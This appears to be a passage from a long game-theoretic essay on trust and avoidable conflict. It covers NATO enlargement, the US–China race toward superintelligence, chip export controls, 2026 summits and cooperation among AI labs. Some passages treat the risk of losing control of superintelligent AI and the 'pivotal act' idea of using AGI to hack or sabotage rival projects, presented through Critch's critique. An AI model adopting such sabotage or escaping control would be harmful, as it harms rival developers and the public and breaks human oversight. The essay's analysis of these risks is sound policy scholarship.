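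Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, argues more generally that arming to deter an attack can make war more attractive to the state that arms. To deter North, South must arm until North would no longer benefit from attacking. Paying for those weapons makes peace less valuable to South, which now has more to gain from a war that would end the expense. North must therefore arm more to deter South, which makes peace less valuable to North too. Unlike the standard security dilemma, this feedback does not depend on each side being uncertain about what the other wants. Rivals may therefore spend heavily on arms even if neither has misjudged the other, and reassurance will help only if it lets them spend less.

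Weapons suited to attack may not always make outcomes worse. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extends Fearon's model and argues that under certain conditions a greater advantage for the attacker leads to better outcomes.

### NATO enlargement: one act and two audiences

An act can also build trust with one state while damaging it with another. *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (Kydd, 2001) analyses NATO's admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. To join, candidates had to meet standards on matters such as democracy, civilian control of the army and disputes with their neighbours. States committed to cooperation were willing to meet these standards, which less committed states would have found too demanding. The standards therefore helped NATO identify reliable members and gave candidates a reason to settle old quarrels. But Russia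 was outside the alliance and had reason to fear it, so enlargement damaged trust between Russia and NATO.

NATO's members learned about the candidates from what they did to qualify, while Russia learned about NATO from its decision to expand. Suppose Russia's trust in NATO was 60 per cent, and it thought a benign NATO would enlarge half the time and a hostile one nine times in ten. After enlargement, its trust would fall to about 45 per cent. With the assurance payoffs used earlier, a benign Russia would then stop cooperating. The loss of trust would have been smaller if Russia had believed that a benign NATO had strong reasons to enlarge, such as preventing conflict in central Europe.

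Whether enlargement was worthwhile depends on how it affected cooperation and the chance of war. If the new members' cooperation was worth 6 after subtracting lost cooperation with Russia, and a war would cause a loss of 120, including the value of the peace it would end, enlargement was worthwhile unless it raised the chance of war by more than 5 percentage points. Between nuclear powers, with L at 10,000, a rise of more than 0.06 points would outweigh the benefit. But enlargement could also have lowered the chance of war by deterring an attack on the new members, in which case even a serious loss of Russian trust might have been worth accepting.

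Events since 1999 don't settle whether enlargement was worth its cost. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, and neither country was a NATO member. Supporters of enlargement can point out that Russia has not invaded a member. Critics can reply that enlargement made Russia more hostile and left the countries outside the alliance in greater danger. If Marten is right that other causes explain most of the downturn, the cost of the lost trust was smaller than Kydd's account suggests.

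### Conditions for the argument

The table shows how these results bear on the claim that damaging trust is especially costly when conflict can be avoided. "Reverses" means that a hostile act can lower the expected cost of conflict.

| Condition | Effect on the claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides want peace, and mistrust is near the threshold | Holds strongly | A small loss of trust can start a fight that neither side wants |
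| Both sides want peace, and mistrust is far below the threshold | Weakens | One act is unlikely to change what either side does |
| The rival is aggressive whatever happens | Weakens | Neither restraint nor hostility changes the chance of conflict |
| The rival will yield if it expects firmness | Reverses | Toughness prevents a clash, unless both sides have already committed themselves |
| The rival is opportunistic and can recognise retaliation | Reverses for retaliation | Restraint would invite more attacks |
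| The defender often mistakes restraint for attack | Partly restored | Much of the retaliation hits a rival that held back |
| The rival believes that compliance will end the pressure | Weakens or reverses | Agreement becomes better than refusal |
| The rival expects the pressure to continue anyway | Holds | It suffers the harm but has no reason to comply |
| The future is long and the injured side can retaliate | Holds more strongly | The aggressor loses many years of cooperation |
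| The future is long and victory would be permanent | Can reverse | The winner gains the future income and can stop arming |
| The act gains one partner's trust and loses a rival's | Depends on the amounts | Gains from the partner may outweigh the added risk from the rival |

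## Does the argument hold between states competing over advanced AI?

*Superintelligence* means AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the competition between the United States and China to build it is a prisoner's dilemma, both will race whether or not they trust each other. The prospect of later retaliation wouldn't restrain them either, because a state that had permanently lost the race couldn't retaliate. If the competition is an assurance game, a loss of trust could start a race that both governments would have preferred to avoid.

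### A race that even the winner might regret

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that competition between states over advanced AI is an assurance game. For the sake of argument, they accept racing advocates' assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. They argue that on these assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous even for the winner.

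A nuclear power that saw its deterrent about to become useless might attack its rival's data centres before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. The leading state would struggle to hide the project because the data centres would be enormous. If spies could steal the results, the lead would disappear, and if they couldn't, the rival would have more reason to attack. Even without a war, the builders might lose control of a system that could, by assumption, defeat the world's armies. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country's courts and legislature.

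A government that believed all this would rather not build superintelligence, provided its rival didn't either. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a payoff of 10 to each side if both hold back and 1 if both race. In their table, read in the usual way with the row player's payoff first, a state gets 2 for holding back alone and 0 for racing alone. Holding back would then be best whatever the rival did, which contradicts their text, so they presumably put these two numbers the wrong way round. Swapping them gives an assurance game:

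| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If x is the chance that China will hold back, the United States expects 10x from holding back and 2x + (1 − x) from racing. Holding back is at least as good as racing when x is one ninth (about 11 per cent) or more. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if each side could check on the other only imperfectly.

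The low threshold depends on the payoff of 0 for holding back alone. Katzke and Futerman say that governments regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst-case outcome, yet this payoff is only one point lower than that of a mutual race. A payoff of −7 would raise the threshold to 50 per cent, and −71 would raise it to 90 per cent.

Another of their examples also implies a threshold of 90 per cent. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too. Including the risk of war, which the example leaves out, would lower the threshold, but the example shows that states can need a great deal of trust to avoid a race even when it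 is dangerous for everyone.

### How the danger of losing control changes the game

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty seemed "fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his argument that any agreement would be extremely unstable, because a state a few months behind might never catch up. He mentions both the incentive to race ahead and the fear that others will act on it. The incentive alone would make the race a prisoner's dilemma. The fear can also start a race in an assurance game, but in that game good evidence about the rival can reduce the fear.

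The essay that quotes him argues that the type of game depends on how likely the winner is to lose control. Suppose winning is worth W, losing costs W, and a loss of control costs both sides D. If q is the chance that the winner loses control, a state that races alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, while neither side gains or loses anything if both hold back. The temptation to race alone therefore disappears once q is above

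W / (W + D)

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, both sides would stop once the risk of disaster reached 10 per cent. Some opponents of a treaty say the risk would have to be well over 50 per cent, which is true only if losing control is less bad than winning is good.

Even above this point, a state still has to trust its rival. If both sides are equally likely to win a race, the same payoffs imply that a state should hold back only if the chance that its rival will do so is at least (1 − q)W / qD. With D at nine times W, this gives:

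| Chance that the winner loses control | Type of game | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | prisoner's dilemma | no amount is enough |
| 10% | on the boundary | 100% |
| 15% | assurance game | 63% |
| 20% | assurance game | 44% |
| 50% | assurance game | 11% |

A hostile act that cut trust from 70 to 50 per cent would start a race if both governments put the danger at 15 per cent, but not if they put it at 20. Convincing both governments that superintelligence is hard to control could therefore help as much as convincing them of each other's good intentions. Convincing only one of them might achieve little, because the other would still race.

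### Could either side check?

Trust would matter less if each government could see what the other was building. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing secrets that would help an attacker. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that such inspections are easiest when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and the technology has not spread throughout the economy.

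Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests. They think a superintelligence project would pass them because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites could detect. But several American companies openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most tasks while also selling ordinary products, and satellite images of a data centre don't show what its chips are doing.

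*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, presents conflicting views on what would make such a race dangerous. Vaynman and Volpe, who contributed to it, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance by giving them distinct hardware. That might make some agreements possible, but it wouldn't show whether a civilian laboratory was close to superintelligence.

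### Promises that may not survive a shift in power

Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote in 2025 that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". If they are right, hostile acts can't do much further damage to trust on this point, and governments should rely on deterrence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, object that Hendrycks and Khoja don't consider whether a state could deliberately build such trust.

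Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead that would let it impose its preferred outcomes on all other states and keep doing so. This is a commitment problem because the United States would have to promise restraint before it gained the power to break the promise safely.

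In the model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival, here China, decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If there is no war, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to use it against China. If it does, China loses V_B, which is more than c, and the United States gains V_D if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained.

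China does better by not attacking if the chance that the United States will use its advantage is at most c/V_B. If China would lose 20 from war (c) and 100 from domination (V_B), for example, it can tolerate a risk of up to 20 per cent.

In Kydd's reassurance game, a benign state could prove itself by taking a risk that a hostile state wouldn't take. That rarely works here, because an aggressive United States has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one does. Suppose the United States has to give up m to look peaceful. An aggressive government ends up with V_D − m if it does so and −c if it doesn't, so it will give up anything up to V_D + c. A restrained government loses only c in a war, so it would rather fight than give up enough to deter an aggressive one from doing the same.

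Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal:

| Kind of cost | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| *Sunk*: the state pays now, whatever it does later | Funding research to make AI systems obey rules about other countries' sovereignty | An aggressive state would pay too |
| *Installment*: the state pays later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research | An aggressive state would pay too |
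| *Tying hands*: the state pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise, backed by a law that gives Congress more say over a first strike | Voters may not punish a betrayal that benefits them, and other states may be unable to |
| *Reducible*: the state pays now but recovers the cost by keeping its word | Keeping AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them | The price may have to be enormous |

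Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they increase the penalty for breaking a commitment. If the penalty is at least V_D, even an aggressive United States will hold back, and China doesn't need to know which type it faces. China could then rely on the United States without trusting it in Kydd's sense. Such an arrangement could survive a hostile act that ruined trust, as long as the penalty still worked.

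The penalty has to remain large enough after the balance of power changes. Patell and Guest call this the *power-shift problem*. If AI made the American economy many times larger, a sum that seems huge today might be trivial by the time it was needed. A dominant United States might also care much less about its reputation. Patell and Guest therefore also discuss ways to make an attack impossible, such as weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, but these would need technology and inspections that don't yet exist.

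The *type-shift problem* arises because a government's preferences can change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or a president may become less restrained once domination is possible. If the chance of such a change is p, China should attack if p exceeds c/V_B, even if it is certain that the present government is benign. With the numbers above, a 25 per cent chance of a change is high enough that China should attack. China's trust in one president therefore matters less than its trust in what American governments generally do. A hostile policy that presidents of both parties continue is evidence about the country, and may be harder for a new president to undo.

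### Why doubt about the technology helps

These results assume that the United States will certainly gain a decisive advantage. Reassurance is easier if China doubts that such an advantage is possible or that the United States will get it. If s is China's estimate of the chance that the United States will get the advantage, and h is its estimate of the chance that the United States would then use it against China, China has no reason to attack as long as

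s × h ≤ c/V_B

| China's estimate that the US will gain a decisive advantage | Highest chance of hostile use that China can tolerate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 20% or less | 100% |

The table uses the same invented costs of 20 and 100. In the last row, China holds off even if it has no trust. Patell and Guest add that China might expect to catch up eventually, in which case American promises would only have to last until then.

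There are good reasons to think s should be low. In the RAND collection, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to make a nuclear power safe to attack, because the attacker couldn't test its plan under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a government might attack because it wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, states that were losing a race to transformative AI regularly attacked the leading state. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such attacks are in reality.

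The condition also shows that a hostile act connected with AI could do harm in two ways. It raises h if it suggests that the United States wants to dominate China, and it raises s if it slows China's progress.

### American chip controls

The United States has required licences to export certain advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Biden administration introduced and later tightened the rules, and President Trump then eased them. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Trump said in December 2025 that the American chip designer Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers and pay the United States a quarter of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

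Washington tightened the controls again on 19 November 2026, when a new licensing rule on overseas access to advanced computing took effect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy Nvidia's best chips had been able to rent time on them abroad, and TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* says the rule addresses this gap.

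Defenders of the controls say that China will agree to a mutual pause only if the alternative is a race it is losing. They think a state should give up such an advantage as part of an agreement, not beforehand. They also argue that the diplomatic damage is already done, so easing the controls would give China more computing power without making it forget that the United States had imposed them. If no agreement is coming, they would rather the United States kept its lead.

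Critics reply that a deal needs both leverage and trust, and that the United States already has plenty of leverage over China but little of its trust. They doubt that Washington meant to trade the controls for a pause, since neither Biden nor Trump was seeking one. They think Washington should have offered China an agreement first and imposed controls only if it refused, so that Beijing knew what the controls were for. They accept that easing the controls wouldn't restore all the lost trust, but they expect it to do less harm than keeping them.

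Critics also worry about the effect on norms. They compare AI chips to oil or steel, mostly civilian goods with some military uses, and say that states usually reserve embargoes on such goods for countries like Russia that have attacked others. If China faces an embargo anyway, they argue, it has less reason to avoid aggression. Defenders answer that states often refuse to sell rivals technology with military uses, such as satellite parts. Which side is right depends partly on how similar chips are to goods like oil, and AI's growing military importance favours the defenders.

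### What the two sides disagree about

The formula for the oil terminal can separate these disagreements. Let p₁ be the chance of conflict if the United States keeps the controls and p₀ the chance if it eases them. L is what the United States would lose in a conflict, b is what the controls would be worth to it in a conflict, and V is the value of peace. The last term, v, is the value of the peacetime cooperation that China withholds because of the controls, minus any benefit the controls bring in peacetime.

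The controls may make conflict more likely by reducing trust and less likely by providing leverage. Call the increase τ and the reduction λ, so that p₁ − p₀ = τ − λ. Keeping the controls leaves the United States worse off if

(τ − λ)(L + V) + (1 − p₁)v > p₁b

| | Defenders | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| τ, the added risk from lost trust | Small, because easing the controls would restore little trust | Larger, because keeping them does further damage |
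| λ, the risk removed by leverage | Large, because a losing race makes agreement attractive | Small, because Washington isn't offering a deal |
| v, the cooperation lost in peacetime | Small, because China would cooperate little anyway | Large, because the controls spoil later talks |
| b, the value of the controls in a conflict | Large, because they preserve an American lead | Smaller, because an American superintelligence might also escape control |

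Nobody has measured any of these quantities, but the formula still shows which arguments bear on the decision. Defenders are right that irreversible damage should not affect what the United States does next, because it would raise p₀ and p₁ equally and cancel out of τ. Easing the controls might still restore some trust, since relations between the two countries recovered after the Korean War, although this took decades and the help of a common enemy. The argument from past damage is also a poor defence of the November rule, because a new restriction can do further damage.

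As with the sanctions over the shared river, λ depends partly on whether China believes that concessions would end the controls. The United States has tightened and eased the controls without tying them to any Chinese promise about superintelligence, so China has little reason to expect that such a promise would bring relief.

Leverage can also make an agreement harder for the United States to accept. Critics doubt that China would agree to stay behind permanently, because its official history blames a century of foreign humiliation partly on technological backwardness. An equal deal would require the United States to give up its lead. Effective controls increase that lead, so they may make the United States less willing to negotiate even as they make China more willing.

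Much of the dispute is about whether the conflict is avoidable. Many defenders of the controls think the United States and China will race with or without them, so τ and λ are both close to zero and the lead matters most. Critics who think an agreement is possible have more reason to worry about τ. Both positions fit the general argument about avoidable conflict. But an inevitable race need not lead to war, so defenders who have given up on stopping the race should still ask whether the controls make an attack more likely.

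Chip controls are a harder case than the oil terminal because b might be huge. If the controls decided which country gained a decisive advantage, they could be worth almost as much as avoiding the war. The danger of losing control of AI reduces b, since winning is worth less if the winner can't control what it has built. But that danger could also increase b, if the United States would use its lead to slow down and work on safety. Smuggling reduces b but may not reduce the loss of trust. Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggled chips on 3 December 2026.

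### US–China talks in 2026

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI, which the White House now calls "super intelligence" regardless of its abilities. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the talks will cover risks and benefits, that the next meeting is due by November, and that the two governments also planned a communication channel for serious incidents.

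Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response, and Trump's administration was divided over chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Yet *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly summit, with hand-holding and a brief hug, that left the dispute over AI chips unresolved. The leaders agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always take part in military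 decisions that use AI.

The promises made at the summit required very little of either side, and a government planning to break them would also have made them. So although defenders of the controls can fairly point out that a new restriction didn't stop the talks, the summit is weak evidence about whether the controls would spoil a more demanding agreement, such as one to limit the development of superintelligence. The two leaders remained far apart on that kind of agreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules. Leverage over China can't produce a treaty as long as American policy is to oppose such rules.

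Xi's call for cooperation is weak evidence of his intentions, because a state that is behind has reason to want its rival to slow down. Chinese officials' actions at home may be better evidence. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that American researchers warn about. If China's leaders share these fears, the race is more likely to be an assurance game, and American acts that damage trust are more likely to matter.

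Chinese officials are also suspicious of American warnings. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that Beijing has dismissed some of them as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. The chip controls probably make this suspicion worse, because a government that has spent four years limiting China's computing power will find it hard to present a slowdown as a measure for everyone's safety. Beijing might have been suspicious anyway, but critics predicted this kind of harm. Thorbecke also notes that China's own AI safety framework warns that AI development may start to accelerate itself, so Beijing accepts part of the American case despite its distrust.

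Distrust of this kind can turn an accident into a crisis. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beyond the AI Race* that one country may mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and may have little time to find out. Xiao thinks a sweeping agreement may be unrealistic and suggests smaller steps, such as exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, two benign states recovered from a misreading if both knew it had happened, but could fight forever if only one did. The channel agreed in September could help ensure that Washington and Beijing both know. However, Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use it for, or what each side would have to tell the other.

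## Does the argument hold for AI developers?

Private companies build most of the AI systems that the United States and China are competing over. A company can lose the trust of its rivals, foreign governments and its own government, and some writers think it could also lose the trust of the AI it builds. Few of these relationships could lead to war, but a breakdown in any of them could leave both sides worse off, for example through sabotage or a careless race to build AI.

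### Planning to stop rivals by force

Some people who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, think the first company to build a safe version should use it to shut down every other AGI project. They call this a *pivotal act*, and reason that otherwise one of those projects will eventually build an AGI that kills everyone. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, accepted the danger but rejected the plan in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He was objecting to methods such as hacking rivals' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their chips, and threatening rivals until they gave in.

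Critch argues that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Staff who expect to attack other companies will find it hard to work with them in good faith, and will start to suspect colleagues who have doubts. When people leave, they still know about the plan. Rivals then fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they hurry to build AGI first and take more risks. The plan damages trust in the same way as the one South's spies found in North's war ministry. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that someone reveals it, the chance that it stays secret for five years is 59 per cent.

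He suggested that companies should instead show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate AI. He thought humanity should have ways to destroy a runaway AI's hardware, but he didn't want AGI companies to prepare them. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, recommends spreading the work over many people and institutions, which takes more coordination but involves less extreme risk.

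Several readers who replied to Critch agreed about the harm but doubted his alternative. One pointed out that people who favour pivotal acts expect most organisations to ignore the danger, so telling them that this is the United Nations' job doesn't help. Another thought that supporters of pivotal acts gave them a low chance of success but considered regulation even less likely to work.

This is the argument about avoidable conflict again. Suppose a company thinks cooperation will prevent a disaster with probability c, and that preparing to use force would lower this to c′. If cooperation fails, force works with probability s. Preparing to use force improves the odds only if

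s > (c − c′) / (1 − c′)

Force must work more than 12.5 per cent of the time if the plan cuts the chance of cooperation from 30 per cent to 20, but only slightly more than 1 per cent of the time if the plan cuts it from 2 per cent to 1. Someone who thinks cooperation is very unlikely will therefore give little weight to the harm that Critch describes. But the formula leaves out the haste that the plan causes among rivals and the possibility that a failed attack would turn governments against the company, both of which make the plan worse even for a pessimist.

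Another reader suggested that a leading company could protect people without attacking first, for example by shutting down an AI only after it had tried to harm many people. Rivals would have less to fear because they could avoid an attack by keeping their own systems under control.

### What makes rivals cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, ask how AI companies could avoid competing by cutting corners on safety. They assume that many companies would like to be careful, but that a company that is careful alone may lose money and the advantage of being first. They list five conditions that make cooperation easier: developers trust each other, they all gain a lot if they cooperate, a company that cooperates alone loses little, a company that exploits others' caution gains little, and they all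 lose a lot if nobody is careful.

These conditions correspond to the quantities in the assurance game. With R, T, P and S as the payoffs defined for the prisoner's dilemma, and R now larger than T, a company should be careful if the chance that its rival will be careful is at least

(P − S) / (P − S + R − T)

Trust is that chance, and each of the other four conditions changes one payoff. The table starts from the earlier assurance game and changes one number at a time.

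| Condition | Change | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | none | 50% |
| Larger shared gains from care | R rises from 2 to 3 | 33% |
| Smaller loss from being careful alone | S rises from −1 to −0.5 | 33% |
| Smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival | T falls from 1 to 0.5 | 40% |
| Larger shared loss if nobody is careful | P falls from 0 to −0.5 | 33% |

Companies that distrust each other can still cooperate if they change what they stand to gain or lose. Askell and colleagues recommended correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of their work to oversight, and rewarding high standards.

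They also noted that competition over AI may never have a definite end, which would help companies cooperate, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In 2019 they thought the case that the race would end was speculative. That case is stronger now, because AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a company that got far enough ahead might no longer need to fear retaliation.

### Cooperation between rivals in 2026

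This acceleration was one reason why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help because of legal obstacles. He also committed Anthropic, whatever its rivals did, to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

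On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman called for limits on superintelligence a few hours later. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable such AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at some competitive disadvantage.

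The two companies have also begun to exchange information. In November, OpenAI published a record of its models' *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training teaches it particular skills. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on this measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He notes that labs rarely share such data and says he is "responding in kind", as a player of tit-for-tat would. But he thinks that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, and that companies could easily game it.

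The following day, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They were also moving their own systems to safer cryptography.

The joint statement is weaker evidence of trust than the delays. Both companies depend on the internet, so either would have lost by publishing a way to attack it, whatever the other did. A company that delays a new model, however, can lose customers to a rival. Even so, a company that wanted to race might have accepted a six-week delay if its security was too weak to protect the model from thieves, and Amodei gave better security as one of his main reasons.

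Critics suspect the companies are acting in their own interest. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. A leading company can gain from an agreement that preserves the current ranking. It gains much less by slowing down while its rivals continue, so rivals can learn more about Anthropic's motives from what it does alone than from its calls for a joint slowdown.

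None of this is a binding limit, but it makes a 2 per cent chance of cooperation look too pessimistic. An estimate that low would excuse a plan to use force. A company that attacked its rivals now would also lose more than it would have in 2022, because there is more cooperation to lose.

American companies have also cooperated against Chinese ones. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft, to share information about *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. As with NATO enlargement, closer ties among the partners may damage trust with outsiders.

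### Anthropic and China

Anthropic has also tried to influence how the United States treats China. On 14 May 2026 it published "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership". In one scenario, the United States has a commanding lead in AI by 2028. In the other, China is level with the United States, and authoritarian governments shape the technology. Anthropic wanted the US government to do more to keep restricted chips from Chinese labs.

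Anthropic argued that armed forces could put a new AI capability into use within weeks. It also argued that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model that could break into critical infrastructure, the Communist Party would have had first access to it, and that a close race might discourage companies from being careful. Anthropic still hoped for successful talks with China about AI safety.

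Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticises this reasoning in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He studied more than ten earlier technologies, including electricity, and found that they took decades to change economies and armies. He also argues that China is slow to adopt new technology. For example, its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, chip controls could backfire in that time by pushing China to make its own advanced chips.

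Ding also jokes that AGI is always two years away. That part of his case looks weaker after recent AI progress in mathematics. His argument about adoption has held up better, because organisations still have to change how they work before they can make full use of a capable system. But AI may help them do that faster than they adopted electricity.

Ding's view on trust is closer to Anthropic's than his tone suggests. He thinks tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation on safety, especially if inspectors come to rely on devices built into the chips to verify an agreement. But he concedes in a footnote that the controls might be worth this harm, and asks Anthropic to acknowledge it. In terms of the formula for chip controls, he accepts that b could be large enough to justify them but objects to leaving out τ and v. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still favours coordinating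 with China on safety while keeping the controls, and welcomes the new channel for reporting incidents. His support for both coordination and controls doesn't show how much the controls hinder coordination.

Anthropic has given offence in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models on an industrial scale. According to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, many commentators there compared Anthropic to a thief crying thief, saying it had trained its own models on data taken from the internet without permission. The technology site 36Kr saw the accusation as lobbying. Anthropic had already caused resentment in September 2025 by restricting Chinese-controlled companies.

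There is much less evidence that any of this changed what people in China did. A column on the news site Guancha argued that Anthropic's ability to trace individual users was a reason to prefer open models, but this doesn't show that customers switched. Four months after Anthropic published its scenarios, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI. Those talks might have gone further without the ill will, though the chip controls are a more obvious reason for distrust. Anthropic's statements may do more harm by persuading the US government to tighten the controls than by annoying Chinese readers.

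Another Guancha column was more sympathetic. It noted that Anthropic had also refused to give the American military unlimited use of its models, and concluded that the company feared powerful AI in anyone's hands and was not hostile to any particular country. The refusal was better evidence of Anthropic's motives than an accusation against foreign rivals, because an American company loses little by making one, and Anthropic lost a great deal by refusing the Pentagon.

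### Anthropic and the Department of War

On 23 February 2026, the day Anthropic made its accusation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned the company to the Pentagon. According to ChinaTalk, he demanded that it remove the safeguards limiting military use of its model Claude. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for domestic mass surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons. A few days later, President Trump barred the company from all federal contracts. Hegseth said he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries such as the Chinese company Huawei.

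A complete break would have hurt both sides, since the military would have lost a leading supplier and Anthropic a large customer. It was also avoidable, because they could have agreed on a narrower contract or parted without penalties. Each side had some reason to distrust the other. A military planner can't easily rely on a supplier that might refuse a request during a war, and Anthropic could fear that giving in once would lead to more demands.

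As with the sanctions over the shared river, the government's threat gave Anthropic a reason to give way only if Anthropic expected this to end the pressure. Treating a domestic company like a foreign enemy increases the penalty, but it may also make the company less sure that a concession will end the dispute.

More than 550 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The Chinese research firm Weijin, quoting the American commentator Dean Ball, asked whether any technology company was safe in such a political climate. Fear of being treated like Anthropic might make other developers obey, or it might make them avoid military work altogether. Pei-Shiue Hsieh, a Taiwanese defence analyst, worried about the second possibility because he thought China could gain an overwhelming advantage in military AI if Anthropic's resistance spread through Silicon Valley. On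 that view, the government had good reason to want its suppliers' cooperation, and therefore not to frighten them away.

About nine months later, Anthropic and the government were working closely on the weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic consulted officials about what to disclose and when, and urged everyone to follow the steps laid out by the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the administration and the two AI companies coordinated to calm fears about encryption after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. Like China and the United States in 1972, Anthropic and the government had a common problem and could cooperate on it without settling whether they trusted each other. Their cooperation is weak evidence of how either would behave if the military again asked for something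 Anthropic had refused.

### Could an AI system trust its developer?

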